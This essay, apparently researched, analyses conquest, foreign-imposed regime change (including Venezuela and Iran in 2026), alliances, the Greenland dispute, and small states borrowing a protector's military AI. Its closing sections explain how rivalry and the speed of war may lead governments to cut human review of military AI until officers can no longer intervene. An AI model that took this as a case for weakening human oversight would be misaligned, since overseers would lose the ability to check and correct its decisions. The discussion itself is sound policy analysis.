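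Russia seems able to afford to police the territory. In early 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia had 35,000 National Guard troops in the occupied areas. That is about 10 for every 1,000 passport holders in the four regions, half of Quinlivan's ratio, though the count leaves out the ordinary police and the intelligence services. Assuming each of these troops costs ten times local output per head, *n × k* is about 0.1, so Russia would have to extract a tenth of the region's output to cover them.

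Russia almost certainly extracts less from the Ukrainian territory it occupies than it spends there. The fighting destroyed Mariupol's two steelworks, which had been among the largest in Ukraine, and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the biggest in Europe, stopped producing electricity in September 2022. Russia pays for pensions, reconstruction and most of the local budgets. In Crimea, which Russia took almost undamaged, federal money still covered more than half of the regional budget for years after 2014, and the bridge connecting it to Russia cost nearly 4 billion dollars. Russia also pays for the army of several hundred thousand that keeps Ukraine from retaking the land.

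Russia's conquest in Ukraine is a bad investment commercially, yet Russia has continued it for nearly five years. Putin describes Ukrainians and Russians as one people and wants Ukraine out of the Western camp. A government with such aims may accept a permanent financial loss on the territory it takes, as long as it can cover that loss and prevent a revolt.

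## How often do foreign powers replace a government and leave the state in place?

A government that wants obedience from another country can avoid most of the burden of occupying it by removing its leaders and letting more cooperative ones take over. Political scientists call this foreign-imposed regime change, and since 1945 it has been much more common than the conquest of whole states. In the first two months of 2026, the United States captured the president of Venezuela, and an American and Israeli attack killed the supreme leader of Iran.

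### What counts as regime change

The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten define foreign-imposed regime change as the forcible removal of a state's leader by another government, where the state "remains formally sovereign afterward". Their dataset contains 107 cases since 1816, according to ISSF, an online forum that reviews security research. The sovereignty condition separates regime change from conquest, but the two categories overlap under Fazal's coding, because the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq count as both.

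Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* (2021) has a longer list of 120 cases between 1816 and 2008. Downes sorts them by what the intervener changed, according to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Some interveners replaced only the leader. Soviet troops did this in Afghanistan in December 1979, when they killed President Hafizullah Amin and installed a rival from the same communist party. Others also built new institutions, as the United States did in Japan after 1945.

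In a third group of cases, foreign powers restored an earlier government. France sent an army into Spain in 1823 to restore King Ferdinand VII's absolute power. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, cites the return of the French, Belgian and Dutch governments after the Allied victory in 1945.

Foreign powers can also replace a government in secret. In 1953, American and British intelligence officers helped Iranian officers overthrow Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh, and the United States did not admit its part for decades. A covert operation costs far less than an invasion, but it usually needs people inside the country who are willing to act.

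### How common is it?

Downes's 120 cases amount to one every 19 months. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, a review of Downes's book by the anti-war group World Beyond War, gives the totals by intervener. The United States took part in 33 cases, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, Prussia or Germany in 14 and France in 11. Guatemala comes next with eight, because its nineteenth-century rulers repeatedly installed friendly presidents in Honduras and El Salvador. A country can therefore replace foreign governments without being a great power if its neighbours are weak enough.

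The practice is much older than 1816. *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (Owen 2002) identifies 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to promote particular institutions in another, such as a religion, a monarchy or communism. That is between four and five a decade. The cases fall into three clusters, which roughly match the wars of religion, the struggle between monarchy and republicanism after the French Revolution, and the twentieth-century contest among communism, fascism and liberal democracy. The last cluster began before 1945 and continued after it, so 1945 was much less of a turning point for this practice than for conquest.

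Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist who studies covert action, searched American archives for secret attempts to change governments during the Cold War. O'Rourke said on the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that a case needed at least three primary sources to count. The search found 64 attempts, and US-backed forces came to power in 25 of them (39 per cent). The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, compares these covert attempts with six overt American attempts between 1947 and 1989.

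O'Rourke thinks the list probably misses some cases. It also includes secret help for parties in foreign elections, so not every success brought down a leader. With those reservations, 25 successes in about 5,200 state-years give a rate of nearly 0.5 per cent a year. That is about 14 times the rate of violent state death since 1945 on Fazal's coding, and it covers only one country's secret operations.

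### Did regime change take the place of conquest?

Cambodia's history suggests that foreign powers came to replace governments where they had once annexed territory. In the 1830s the Vietnamese emperor annexed much of Cambodia and governed it as a province. When Vietnam invaded again at the end of 1978, it drove out the Khmer Rouge government and installed Cambodians who had broken with the Khmer Rouge. It withdrew its army in 1989, leaving the border almost unchanged.

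One reason for the shift from annexation to regime change, according to Fazal, is that the norm against conquest protects borders but not governments. Fazal argues that if Russia had installed a puppet government in Kyiv in 2022, it would have gravely harmed Ukrainians without challenging the norm itself. A government that wants to control its neighbour therefore has reason to prefer regime change to annexation.

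If regime change had replaced conquest, it should have become more frequent as conquest declined. Testing this requires splitting Downes's 120 cases at 1945. There are about 25 well-known cases from Hungary in 1956 to Iraq in 2003, including coups in which foreign intelligence services played a large part. Downes's list may well include more, so the table uses a range of 25 to 40 for the cases after 1945. The number of states comes from the Correlates of War list.

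| | 1816–1945 | 1946–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Regime changes per decade | 6–7 | 4–6 |
| Regime changes, annual rate per state | 1.5–1.7% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Violent state deaths, annual rate per state | 0.60% | 0.05% |
| Regime changes for each violent state death | 2–3 | 6–10 |

On these estimates, regime change happened about as often as before or somewhat less. Because there were far more states, the risk to each government fell to between a third and a sixth of its earlier level. The risk of violent state death fell to about a thirteenth. Regime change became the usual way to subdue another state mainly because conquest declined so much faster. Some governments probably did choose regime change as a substitute for conquest, as Vietnam may have done, but there were too few extra regime changes to account for the decline in conquest.

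Both figures for the earlier period include the Second World War, when Germany removed several governments and the Allies later restored them, so a country like Norway can be counted twice. This inflates the earlier rate of regime change and makes the later decline look steeper than it was.

International law gives governments some protection. The UN Charter bans the use of force against a state's political independence as well as its territory, and the General Assembly condemned the invasions of Afghanistan in 1979, Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. But no coalition reversed any of these invasions, as one later did when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Michael Poznansky argues in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) that the United States hid so many of its Cold War attempts to replace governments because it did not want to be seen breaking the rule against intervention. If so, the rule influenced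 how governments intervened more than whether they did.

### What happens afterwards

Regime change tends to go badly for the target country and often for the intervener. Downes found that it increases the risk of civil war, the violent removal of later leaders and conflict between states, according to the summary of his book in Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021). The results are worst when the intervener replaces only the leader, which is also the most common form of regime change.

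Downes gives two main reasons. First, the defeated army may fall apart without surrendering, which leaves armed and trained soldiers without jobs. After the United States dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003, many former officers joined the insurgency. Second, the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign power that installed him and the people he governs, who often want opposite things. In 1839 Britain restored Shah Shuja to the Afghan throne, thirty years after he had lost it. Many Afghans despised him as a British puppet, and assassins killed him in 1842, within months of the British garrison's retreat from Kabul.

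A leader installed by a foreign power may turn against it if he sides with his own people. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) uses a new dataset and a study of the wars in Congo to show that regime change harms relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improves them. In 1997 Rwanda and Uganda helped the rebel Laurent Kabila overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Kabila's dependence on Rwandan officers made him unpopular at home, and in July 1998 he ordered Rwandan troops to leave. Rwanda and Uganda invaded within days. They failed to reach the capital, and the war that followed drew in several other African states.

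*Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten 2013) examined 70 twentieth-century regime changes and found that they rarely led to democracy. Interveners succeeded more often when they built new institutions in a country that was already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions or had some experience of elected government. West Germany and Japan met most of these conditions, while Iraq met few.

It is hard to tell how much of this harm the interventions caused. Owen found that interveners usually chose countries that were already unstable, so some of them would have had a civil war anyway. Interveners also rarely overthrow governments they get on well with. The Congolese case is fairly convincing because Kabila began as an ally of Rwanda, and their quarrel grew out of the way he had come to power.

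### Venezuela in 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets across northern Venezuela to suppress its air defences, while special forces attacked President Nicolás Maduro's compound in Caracas and captured him and his wife, Cilia Flores. The operation took about two and a half hours. Around 80 people died, including 32 members of Cuba's military and intelligence services, and seven American soldiers were hurt. Maduro and Flores have pleaded not guilty in New York to drug-trafficking charges.

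The Trump administration called the raid a law-enforcement operation with military support, although Trump also said openly that he wanted access to Venezuela's oil. The White House did not try to involve the UN Security Council or the Organization of American States, according to the Italian institute IAI, which contrasts this with earlier American interventions such as Iraq in 2003.

The rest of Maduro's government stayed in office. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, first denounced the "kidnapping" and demanded his release. According to the Journal of Democracy, Trump then warned that she could pay "a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro", and her next public message was much more conciliatory. She became acting president on 5 January. Before the end of the month she approved a law that gave private companies control over the production and sale of oil. An amnesty law followed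 in February, and by 8 March the government had released 621 political prisoners. The American embassy in Caracas reopened after being closed for seven years.

The United States has since gained extensive control over Venezuelan policy. It collects the proceeds of the country's oil sales, more than 13 billion dollars so far, and uses the release of the money as leverage over Rodríguez. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has supervised the Venezuelan administration since the raid, according to a *New York Times* investigation that the Venezuelan news site Runrun.es summarised in *Claves* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the same investigation, reports that Rodríguez told a Fox News presenter that Trump would have to approve an interview with her, and that Rubio had to clear an article in which she thanked Trump. It also reports that Washington pressed her to hand over Venezuelans wanted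 by American prosecutors and to avoid doing business with US rivals.

This arrangement avoids the main burden of conquest, since the United States has no occupying army in Venezuela. Trump has claimed that the American share of the oil revenue has already repaid the cost of the operation several times over. Nobody outside the two governments can check this, because there is no independent oversight of the money. The arrangement also depends on Rodríguez continuing to cooperate, and Kabila stopped cooperating with Rwanda after about a year.

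### Has Venezuela died as a state?

Under Fazal's definition, a state dies only if it formally loses control over its foreign policy. Venezuela seems to have lost much of that control in practice. Time published an article titled *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (2026), and an opinion piece in Naked Capitalism, *The US May Not Have Troops on the Ground, But Venezuela's Government* (2026), calls the government "occupied". A researcher at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington has described the country as a de facto protectorate.

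Formally, however, Venezuela still conducts its own foreign relations. It has embassies and a seat at the United Nations, and no treaty transfers its diplomacy to Washington. Rodríguez met Trump on 22 September and addressed the General Assembly the next day as Venezuela's acting leader. Vaz and Koerner (2026), in *Venezuela*, a hostile account from the left, treat the trip as a sign of her submission, and she did thank Trump in the speech. But a state that had died in Fazal's sense would have had no representative to address the Assembly.

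Korea is an example of a formal loss. In November 1905 Japan forced Korean ministers to sign a treaty that gave Japan control of Korea's foreign relations, almost five years before it annexed the country. Cuba's position was closer to Venezuela's. In 1901 the United States made Cuba accept limits on its treaties and debts, and an American right to intervene, as a condition of ending its military occupation. The Correlates of War list nevertheless counts Cuba as a state from 1902.

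The word "formal" in the definition therefore excludes Venezuela. This requirement is useful because researchers can check whether a treaty or an occupation authority exists, whereas influence comes in degrees. If heavy influence were enough, Hungary after 1956 would also count as dead, and so would many states before 1945.

The word also has a serious drawback, which is that formal state deaths could decline even if real domination did not. Since 1945 a government that openly takes over another state's foreign policy has risked sanctions and isolation, so it has good reason to leave that state formally independent. The estimates above suggest that this incentive explains only part of the decline, because regime changes also became rarer relative to the number of states. Lawyers face a similar problem. *Puppet Sovereigns and Occupation by Proxy* (Vishchyk and Pizzi, 2026) considers whether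 a foreign power can occupy a country by controlling a local government that was previously legitimate.

### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked military sites and leaders across Iran and killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989. Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended and offered immunity to soldiers and police who laid down their weapons. Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, had proposed a plan in which strikes and assassinations would set off a popular uprising. Some of Trump's advisers had doubted the plan from the start, and the CIA director called it "farcical".

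No large uprising came. Many Iranians had protested in the preceding weeks, but they had few weapons and expected the security forces to shoot them. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, also told supporters to stay at home until he gave a signal. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the security chief whom many by then regarded as Iran's real leader, but the government kept functioning.

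The attackers also had trouble finding a replacement who could fill Rodríguez's role. Trump said the strikes had killed many of the officials Washington had considered as successors. In May the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had planned to install Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former president known for his hostility to both countries.

By June Trump was saying that he had "never cared about regime change", and the two governments announced that they would sign a memorandum to end the fighting. But American forces struck Iran again around the start of September, and Trump once more called on Iranians to rise up.

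The war against Iran is more accurately described as a failed attempt to replace a government, though Trump has argued that killing so many leaders was itself a regime change. The attackers killed Iran's effective leader, and removing a leader by force meets part of Downes and Monten's definition. But the Islamic Republic kept its institutions, and the attackers did not choose who ran them next.

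The killing was also unusually open. Fazal notes that by the seventeenth century governments regarded the public assassination of foreign leaders as abhorrent, although secret attempts continued. Russia and China condemned the attack on Iran, but Canada supported it, and the president of the European Commission called for a political transition. If other governments tolerate such killings, rulers will have lost a protection much older than the norm against conquest.

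### The danger to rulers

The table lists ten leaders who fell after foreign intervention. Of the nine cases before 2026, Fazal counts only Iraq as a state death.

| Leader | Year | Main foreign power | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad Mosaddegh, Iran | 1953 | United States, Britain | Prison, then house arrest until his death |
| Jacobo Árbenz, Guatemala | 1954 | United States | Exile |
| Imre Nagy, Hungary | 1956 | Soviet Union | Execution in 1958 |
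| Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam | 1963 | United States | Murder during the coup |
| Idi Amin, Uganda | 1979 | Tanzania | Exile |
| Hafizullah Amin, Afghanistan | 1979 | Soviet Union | Death in the assault on his palace |
| Manuel Noriega, Panama | 1989 | United States | Prison |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | 2003 | United States | Execution in 2006 |
| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | 2011 | NATO members | Death at the hands of rebels |
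| Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela | 2026 | United States | Prosecution in New York |

Half is probably too high an estimate of the share who die violently, because these are famous cases and leaders who went quietly into exile get less attention. Still, this list gives a ruler more reason for fear than the rarity of state death suggests. At the rates for 1946–2008, a government had a 3 to 5 per cent chance of losing office through foreign intervention over ten years, while its state had about a half per cent chance of dying violently. The danger was much greater for the declared enemies of a superpower and close to zero for its allies.

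Rulers and their close advisers also decide what weapons to buy and which risks to run. North Korea's state news agency argued in January 2016 that Saddam and Gaddafi had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes. Iraq and Libya still exist, so a government that cared only about the survival of its state would have had little to fear from those examples, but Kim Jong Un had good reason to fear the same fate as their rulers. His nuclear weapons have brought heavy sanctions on North Koreans, but they make an attempt to capture or kill him far more dangerous.

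Rulers who fear losing power can end up weakening their own armies. Coups have removed more than 200 governments since 1950, most of them without decisive foreign help, so many rulers have more to fear from their own officers than from an invasion. They often respond by promoting loyal officers over able ones, splitting the armed forces into rival units and discouraging those units from training together. Saddam did all of this, which helped him survive several plots but left Iraq with an army that fought badly when the Americans invaded.

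## Can a weak state rely on an ally instead of its own forces?

A government that distrusts its own army, or can't afford a strong one, can seek protection from a stronger state. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948. When exiles invaded in January 1955 with the support of Nicaragua's dictator, the Organization of American States sent investigators, the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each, and the invasion collapsed within weeks. Other weak states have given up far more for protection, and some lost it when they needed it most.

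### How protection deters an attacker

An attacker considering a conquest faces the same kind of gamble as one considering a small land grab, except that it also has to estimate *r*, the chance that a protector will fight. The more damage the protector could do, the lower *r* can be and still deter the attack. If the country is worth 10 to the attacker and a war with the protector would leave it 30 worse off (invented figures), a 25 per cent chance of intervention is enough. If the protector has nuclear weapons and the loss would be 1,000, a 1 per cent chance is enough.

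A defence pact raises *r* because a government that publicly breaks its word to one ally gives its other allies reason to doubt it. But the wording usually leaves a government some room to avoid fighting. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, each NATO member responds to an attack on another with "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include sending troops.

Troops stationed in the protected country can raise *r* further, even if they are too few to win. During the Cold War about 12,000 American, British and French soldiers held West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. The economist Thomas Schelling asked what they could do against the Soviet army and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it very hard for their governments to stay out of the war. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that such tripwires work well. They argue that a small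 force can't stop a quick seizure, and that a government may decide not to go to war over a few dead soldiers. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 even though about 500 American military advisers were there.

Supplying arms works differently, because it makes conquest harder even if the protector never fights. If better weapons cut the attacker's net gain from 10 to 4, the chance of intervention needed to deter an attack falls from 25 per cent to 12. Weapons can thus make up for a doubtful promise. They can also keep a state from being eliminated after deterrence has failed, as they have in Ukraine, which had no defence pact.

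When a patron's support is informal, an attacker has to guess *r*. Informal support spares the patron a binding commitment and gives the client a reason not to provoke its neighbours, but the attacker may guess wrong. Kuwait had no defence pact with the United States in 1990. Eight days before Iraq invaded, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait.

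### Do allies deter attacks?

Fazal found no statistically significant link between having an ally and avoiding state death. This is weak evidence that allies are useless, because endangered states have the most reason to look for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an endangered state has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year without an ally and a 1 per cent chance with one, while a safe state has a 0.2 per cent chance. If every endangered state has an ally and no safe state does, states with allies will die five times as often as states without them, even though an alliance halves an endangered state's risk.

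Alliances also differ in what their members promise to do. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, Leeds (2003) argues that alliances matter because they help a potential attacker predict who is likely to join a fight. A promise to defend the target makes a military dispute less likely to start, while a promise to help the attacker or stay neutral makes one more likely.

The ally's strength matters too. Later research that Leeds co-wrote found that potential attackers were 25 per cent less likely to start a dispute with a country with strong allies than with one whose allies were of average strength, according to Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars, so the risk of conquest may not be lower by the same amount.

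Other researchers think that defence pacts provoke conflict, because a rival may see a new alliance as preparation for war and make its own preparations. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-analyses the data used by both camps. It finds signs that pacts deter when the two sides have recently fought or been allied, and provoke only when they have not. A threatened state with a known enemy falls into the first group, so this evidence suggests that a pact should usually help it.

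### Do allies keep their promises?

In 2000 Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell found that allies had kept their promises in about three quarters of the wars between 1816 and 1944 in which the promises applied. Leon Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann later extended the count to 2003 and found that allies had kept them about half the time, with compliance falling from 66 per cent before 1945 to 22 per cent afterwards.

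A state with an ally today may have a better than 22 per cent chance of getting help, because attackers tend to avoid countries whose allies look reliable. The pacts tested in war are therefore mainly the doubtful ones. Suppose 90 out of 100 pacts are so credible that nobody attacks the states they protect. If the other ten are tested and allies honour two of them, the measured rate is 20 per cent, even though allies would have honoured 92 of the 100. The low figure is more worrying for a state whose protector already looks hesitant.

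Even an ally that keeps its promise may fail to save the state. Britain and France declared war on Germany two days after it invaded Poland in 1939, as they had promised, but they did little to help the Polish army, and Poland was under occupation within five weeks.

Governments nevertheless rely on protectors enough to spend less on their own forces. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), David Lake measured how subordinate other states were to the United States, using the number of American troops on their soil and whether they had allies that were not also American allies. States that were more subordinate spent a smaller share of their output on defence. Lake also found that the United States was more likely to come to their aid in a crisis, so they had some reason to spend less. But some of these states might have spent little anyway because they faced little danger.

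Relying on an ally can save a state a lot of money, as NATO shows. In 2014 NATO's European members and Canada spent about 1.4 per cent of their output on defence, compared with 3.7 per cent for the United States. Denmark spent under 1.2 per cent, but raised this to more than 3 per cent by 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and as American support looked less certain. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim for 5 per cent by 2035, including 1.5 per cent for things like roads and cyber defence.

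### Why Kuwait came back and South Vietnam did not

The United States fought to restore Kuwait, which it had never promised to defend, but let South Vietnam fall after promising more than once to protect it.

| | Kuwait, 1990–91 | South Vietnam, 1973–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal promise | None | Named in a protocol to the 1954 South-East Asian defence treaty |
| American combat troops there at the time of the attack | None | None since 1973 |
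| Length of American combat | Six weeks | Eight years, ending in 1973 |
| American dead | About 150 in battle | About 58,000 |
| Attacker's great-power support | None | Soviet Union and China |

Iraq overran Kuwait in two days. More than half a million American troops then gathered in Saudi Arabia and the Gulf, and in February 1991 the coalition's ground forces drove the Iraqis out in 100 hours. Other governments, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid almost 90 per cent of the $61 billion that the war cost the United States.

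Kuwait's restoration is the best recent example of an ally substituting for a state's own forces, because Kuwait's army contributed little to it. Deterrence would still have been far better, since Iraqi troops killed hundreds of Kuwaitis, looted the country and set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left. When Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961, British troops landed within a week and Iraq did not invade, though it may not have planned to. After 1991 Kuwait signed a defence agreement with the United States and let American forces stay.

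The last American troops left South Vietnam in March 1973, after years of fighting there. President Richard Nixon had written privately to South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would "respond with full force" if North Vietnam broke the peace agreement. But Congress banned further American combat in Indochina from August 1973, and Nixon resigned a year later. American military aid to South Vietnam fell from more than $2 billion in the 1973 budget year to $700 million in 1975.

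American advisers had trained the South Vietnamese army to fight like the American army, with helicopters, air strikes and a great deal of ammunition. As American money ran out, aircraft stood idle for lack of fuel and parts, and gunners rationed their shells. President Thieu made things worse in March 1975 by ordering a hasty retreat from the Central Highlands, which turned into a rout. Saigon fell on 30 April. An army with simpler equipment might have been weaker in 1972 but less dependent on decisions in Washington.

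Two cases can't establish a rule, but in these two a written promise mattered less than what defending the country would take. Kuwait had oil, flat desert and an isolated enemy. Keeping the promise to South Vietnam would have meant returning to a war that most American voters wanted to be over.

### What a client gives up

Protectors usually want something in return. Denmark sent more than 18,000 soldiers to fight alongside Americans in Afghanistan and suffered one of the highest casualty rates per head, as CFR notes. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for nuclear weapons, the one weapon that might have let it manage without a protector. In the mid-1970s the United States made it cancel the purchase by warning that their alliance was at stake.

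A client also faces two opposite dangers, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder called abandonment and entrapment. If it keeps its distance, the protector may leave, as the United States did when it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980. If it stays close, it may be drawn into the protector's wars.

For Denmark, the danger in 2026 came from the protector itself.

### The dispute over Greenland

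Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark but governs most of its own affairs and has a legal right to become independent. A 1951 agreement allows American bases there. According to *Greenland's New US Deal* (Hudson-Dean, 2026), the United States had 17 installations and more than 10,000 personnel on the island at the height of the Cold War. The United States now has one base there, Pituffik, with about 200 American military personnel.

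Donald Trump's interest in acquiring Greenland became public in 2019. In January 2026, within days of the American raid on Caracas, the White House said he was discussing how to get it and that the options included military force (Rasmussen and Jacobsen, *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump*, 2026). Danish and Greenlandic ministers went to Washington, where the two sides did not settle their disagreement but set up a working group. European allies sent small contingents to Greenland, officially for an exercise. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Stands Out in the US-Greenland-Denmark Agreement* (2026) describes them as preparing for a possible American invasion. They could not have stopped one, but they were in effect a tripwire against Denmark's main protector, because an invader would have had to fight or capture soldiers from several NATO countries.

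Trump then threatened to put tariffs on European allies until the United States got Greenland, and suggested he might leave NATO, according to *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026). On 21 January, he ruled out force in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hours later he cancelled the tariffs, saying that he and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had agreed on the framework of a deal.

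It is not clear what changed his mind. The Atlantic Council's *By taking a win on Greenland* suggests a combination of Danish and Greenlandic resistance, European solidarity, nervous financial markets and unhappiness in Congress. None of these required Denmark to be able to defend the island, but several depended on the attacker being a democracy with close economic ties to Europe, so a small state threatened by a different great power couldn't count on them.

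Negotiators spent the next eight months on the details. An early idea was to make the bases sovereign American territory. Chatham House's *If Trump's 'framework' Greenland agreement relies on creating 'sovereign' bases* (2026) warned that this could cause lasting legal problems, since Greenland has a right to independence. Britain had faced a similar problem over the Chagos Islands, which it separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent and where it kept a military base.

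Trump announced an agreement on 18 September 2026 and signed it in New York four days later with the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers, Mette Frederiksen and Jens-Frederik Nielsen. He said it gave the United States "permanent control" over Greenland's security. The text, which the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, is more modest and reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand Pituffik and open sites at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It may also propose other sites, but the details must be settled by mutual agreement. If officials can't agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The text doesn't make clear whether Denmark could refuse a new base or only dispute its details.

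Other terms limit whom Greenland can deal with. No country outside NATO may have a military installation or a lasting military presence there. Foreign investment in sensitive sectors such as airports, mining and hydropower may come only from NATO members, NATO's partners and EU states (Jørgensen, *Investeringsscreeningslov på dagsordenen i november*, 2026). The agreement has no end date. If Greenland becomes independent, it will stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026).

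Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The pro-independence party Naleraq complained that Greenland had gained nothing economically. ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reports that the Danish parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, and that only a diplomatic note was still needed to bring it into force.

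### Who won?

Chatham House's *Denmark's Greenland deal with Trump is a victory for diplomacy over bullying* (2026) credits Denmark with rallying support, reducing publicity around the quarrel and addressing the American interests behind Trump's public demands. The Irish Times' *Greenland deal a reward for US bullying* (2026) argues that the agreement compromises Danish sovereignty and gives Washington more say over the island.

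Denmark kept Greenland, the main thing at stake, and much of what it conceded was not new. Svendsen (2026), in *Trump's Greenland Deal*, thinks the United States could have made most of its gains without threatening anyone. It may not use those gains soon. Rebecca Pincus points out in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's interview that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 doesn't contain the word "Arctic".

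Greenland gave up more than Denmark did. Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen, a Danish scholar of the Arctic, says in Klingert (2026), *Arktis-ekspert om ny Grønlandsaftale*, that Greenlanders can no longer keep their options open with several powers. They tried to between 2014 and 2018, when Chinese companies sought to build airports and invest in a rare-earth mine, but American pressure through Copenhagen helped to block them. Greenland wanted Chinese investment partly to reduce its dependence on Danish subsidies. It had also lost income from the American base in 2014, when the Pentagon gave the maintenance contract to an American company. Under the new agreement, the United States is to favour Greenlandic suppliers as far as possible.

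An independent Greenland would thus start with part of its foreign policy already fixed, rather like Cuba in 1902. It would still be a state by Fazal's definition, since it would keep its own diplomacy and would have accepted the limits by treaty. But it would have little freedom to change protectors, which is a weak state's usual defence against a demanding protector.

The Greenland dispute also gave other allies a reason to depend less on the United States. Stephen Pomper of the International Crisis Group expected them to hold NATO together and help Denmark resist while preparing for less American support, according to the International Bar Association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order*.

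### Borrowing a protector's military AI

A small country can buy military AI from its protector, much as it buys fighter planes. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones and reports to help officers find targets. The purchase took about six months from the first statement of requirements. Maven serves NATO's operational command, so members like Luxembourg and Iceland benefit from it without building a similar system. This weakens the argument that every state must develop military AI or fall behind.

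But while a rifle still works after its supplier changes sides, software that runs on someone else's servers may not. Such help can also end much faster than American aid to South Vietnam, which shrank over two years. In early March 2025, days after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the American government had paid for. Access resumed about a week later, once Ukraine had accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire.

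Companies can also cut off an army they supply. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. Israel is one of America's closest military partners, and the American government had not asked for the cut-off. Dependence on a supplier can therefore restrain a client as well as endanger it, since Microsoft limited surveillance in a way that Israel's own government had not. The restraint may not last long if another company will take the contract.

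Whether a weak state should borrow its protector's AI system or build its own depends partly on how much worse its own would be. If its own were 60 per cent as useful (an invented figure), borrowing would be better on average as long as the chance of losing access in a war was below 40 per cent. But the average is misleading because the risks of losing military support and losing access are correlated. A protector that refuses to send troops may also withhold its software, and even a mediocre system of the client's own would then be very valuable.

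Allies have responded by spreading the risk, buying from other suppliers as well as American ones. In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, but the next month it announced it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters, which need regular American software updates and parts. France has gone further towards independence, and in January 2026 its defence ministry announced an agreement to use AI models from the French company Mistral. A government can also run an openly published model on its own computers. Nobody could switch the model off from abroad, but the government would have to arrange its own improvements.

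A client that borrows weapons may also lose some control over human review. The supplier designs the screens, chooses the default settings and sets how long an officer has to object. The client could insist on slower checks for its own weapons, but this would be harder in a shared air defence network, where each member needs the others' data within seconds. The Greenland agreement provides for American military access to set up Golden Dome, the missile defence system that Trump has promised. If part of the system goes to Greenland, Danish and Greenlandic ministers may have a say over the site, but the United States will decide how much of the decision to fire to leave to software.

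## How strongly does the risk of defeat push states to delegate to AI?

A client state may have little say over how much human review its protector's AI systems get. The protector has to decide this first, usually with a rival in mind. Most writers on AI risk expect rivalry to push governments towards less review. They point to several pressures, and only some of these depend on what happens to states that lose wars.

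### How rivalry could reduce human review

The general argument predates today's AI. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described what he called military–economic adaptationism. People can refuse a technology, but their states and firms have to compete, and in the long run this competition limits which technologies and ways of organising a society survive. This is close to Waltz's selection argument, with technology in place of military organisation.

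In *Technological Change and the International System*, a statistical study of about two centuries of technology adoption, Milner and Solstad found that countries took up new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. They attribute this to leaders' wish to avoid attack or coercion. Governments therefore seem to react to threats well short of state death. But the speed of adoption tells us little about how closely people supervised the technologies afterwards.

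Review can also lapse because an AI system appears reliable. Hendrycks describes overseers who check a system's output carefully at first, until someone removes the checks to save time after months or years without a correction. But a clean record can be misleading. A system that makes one disastrous error in every 1,000 decisions, on average, has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through its first 500 without one.

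The speed of war adds to the pressure to delegate. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an army that uses AI to act faster leaves its opponent less time to think, so the opponent needs AI too. Eventually officers on both sides can no longer follow events well enough to intervene. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that operations would become too opaque for meaningful oversight, and that failing to adopt a better system might look irresponsible.

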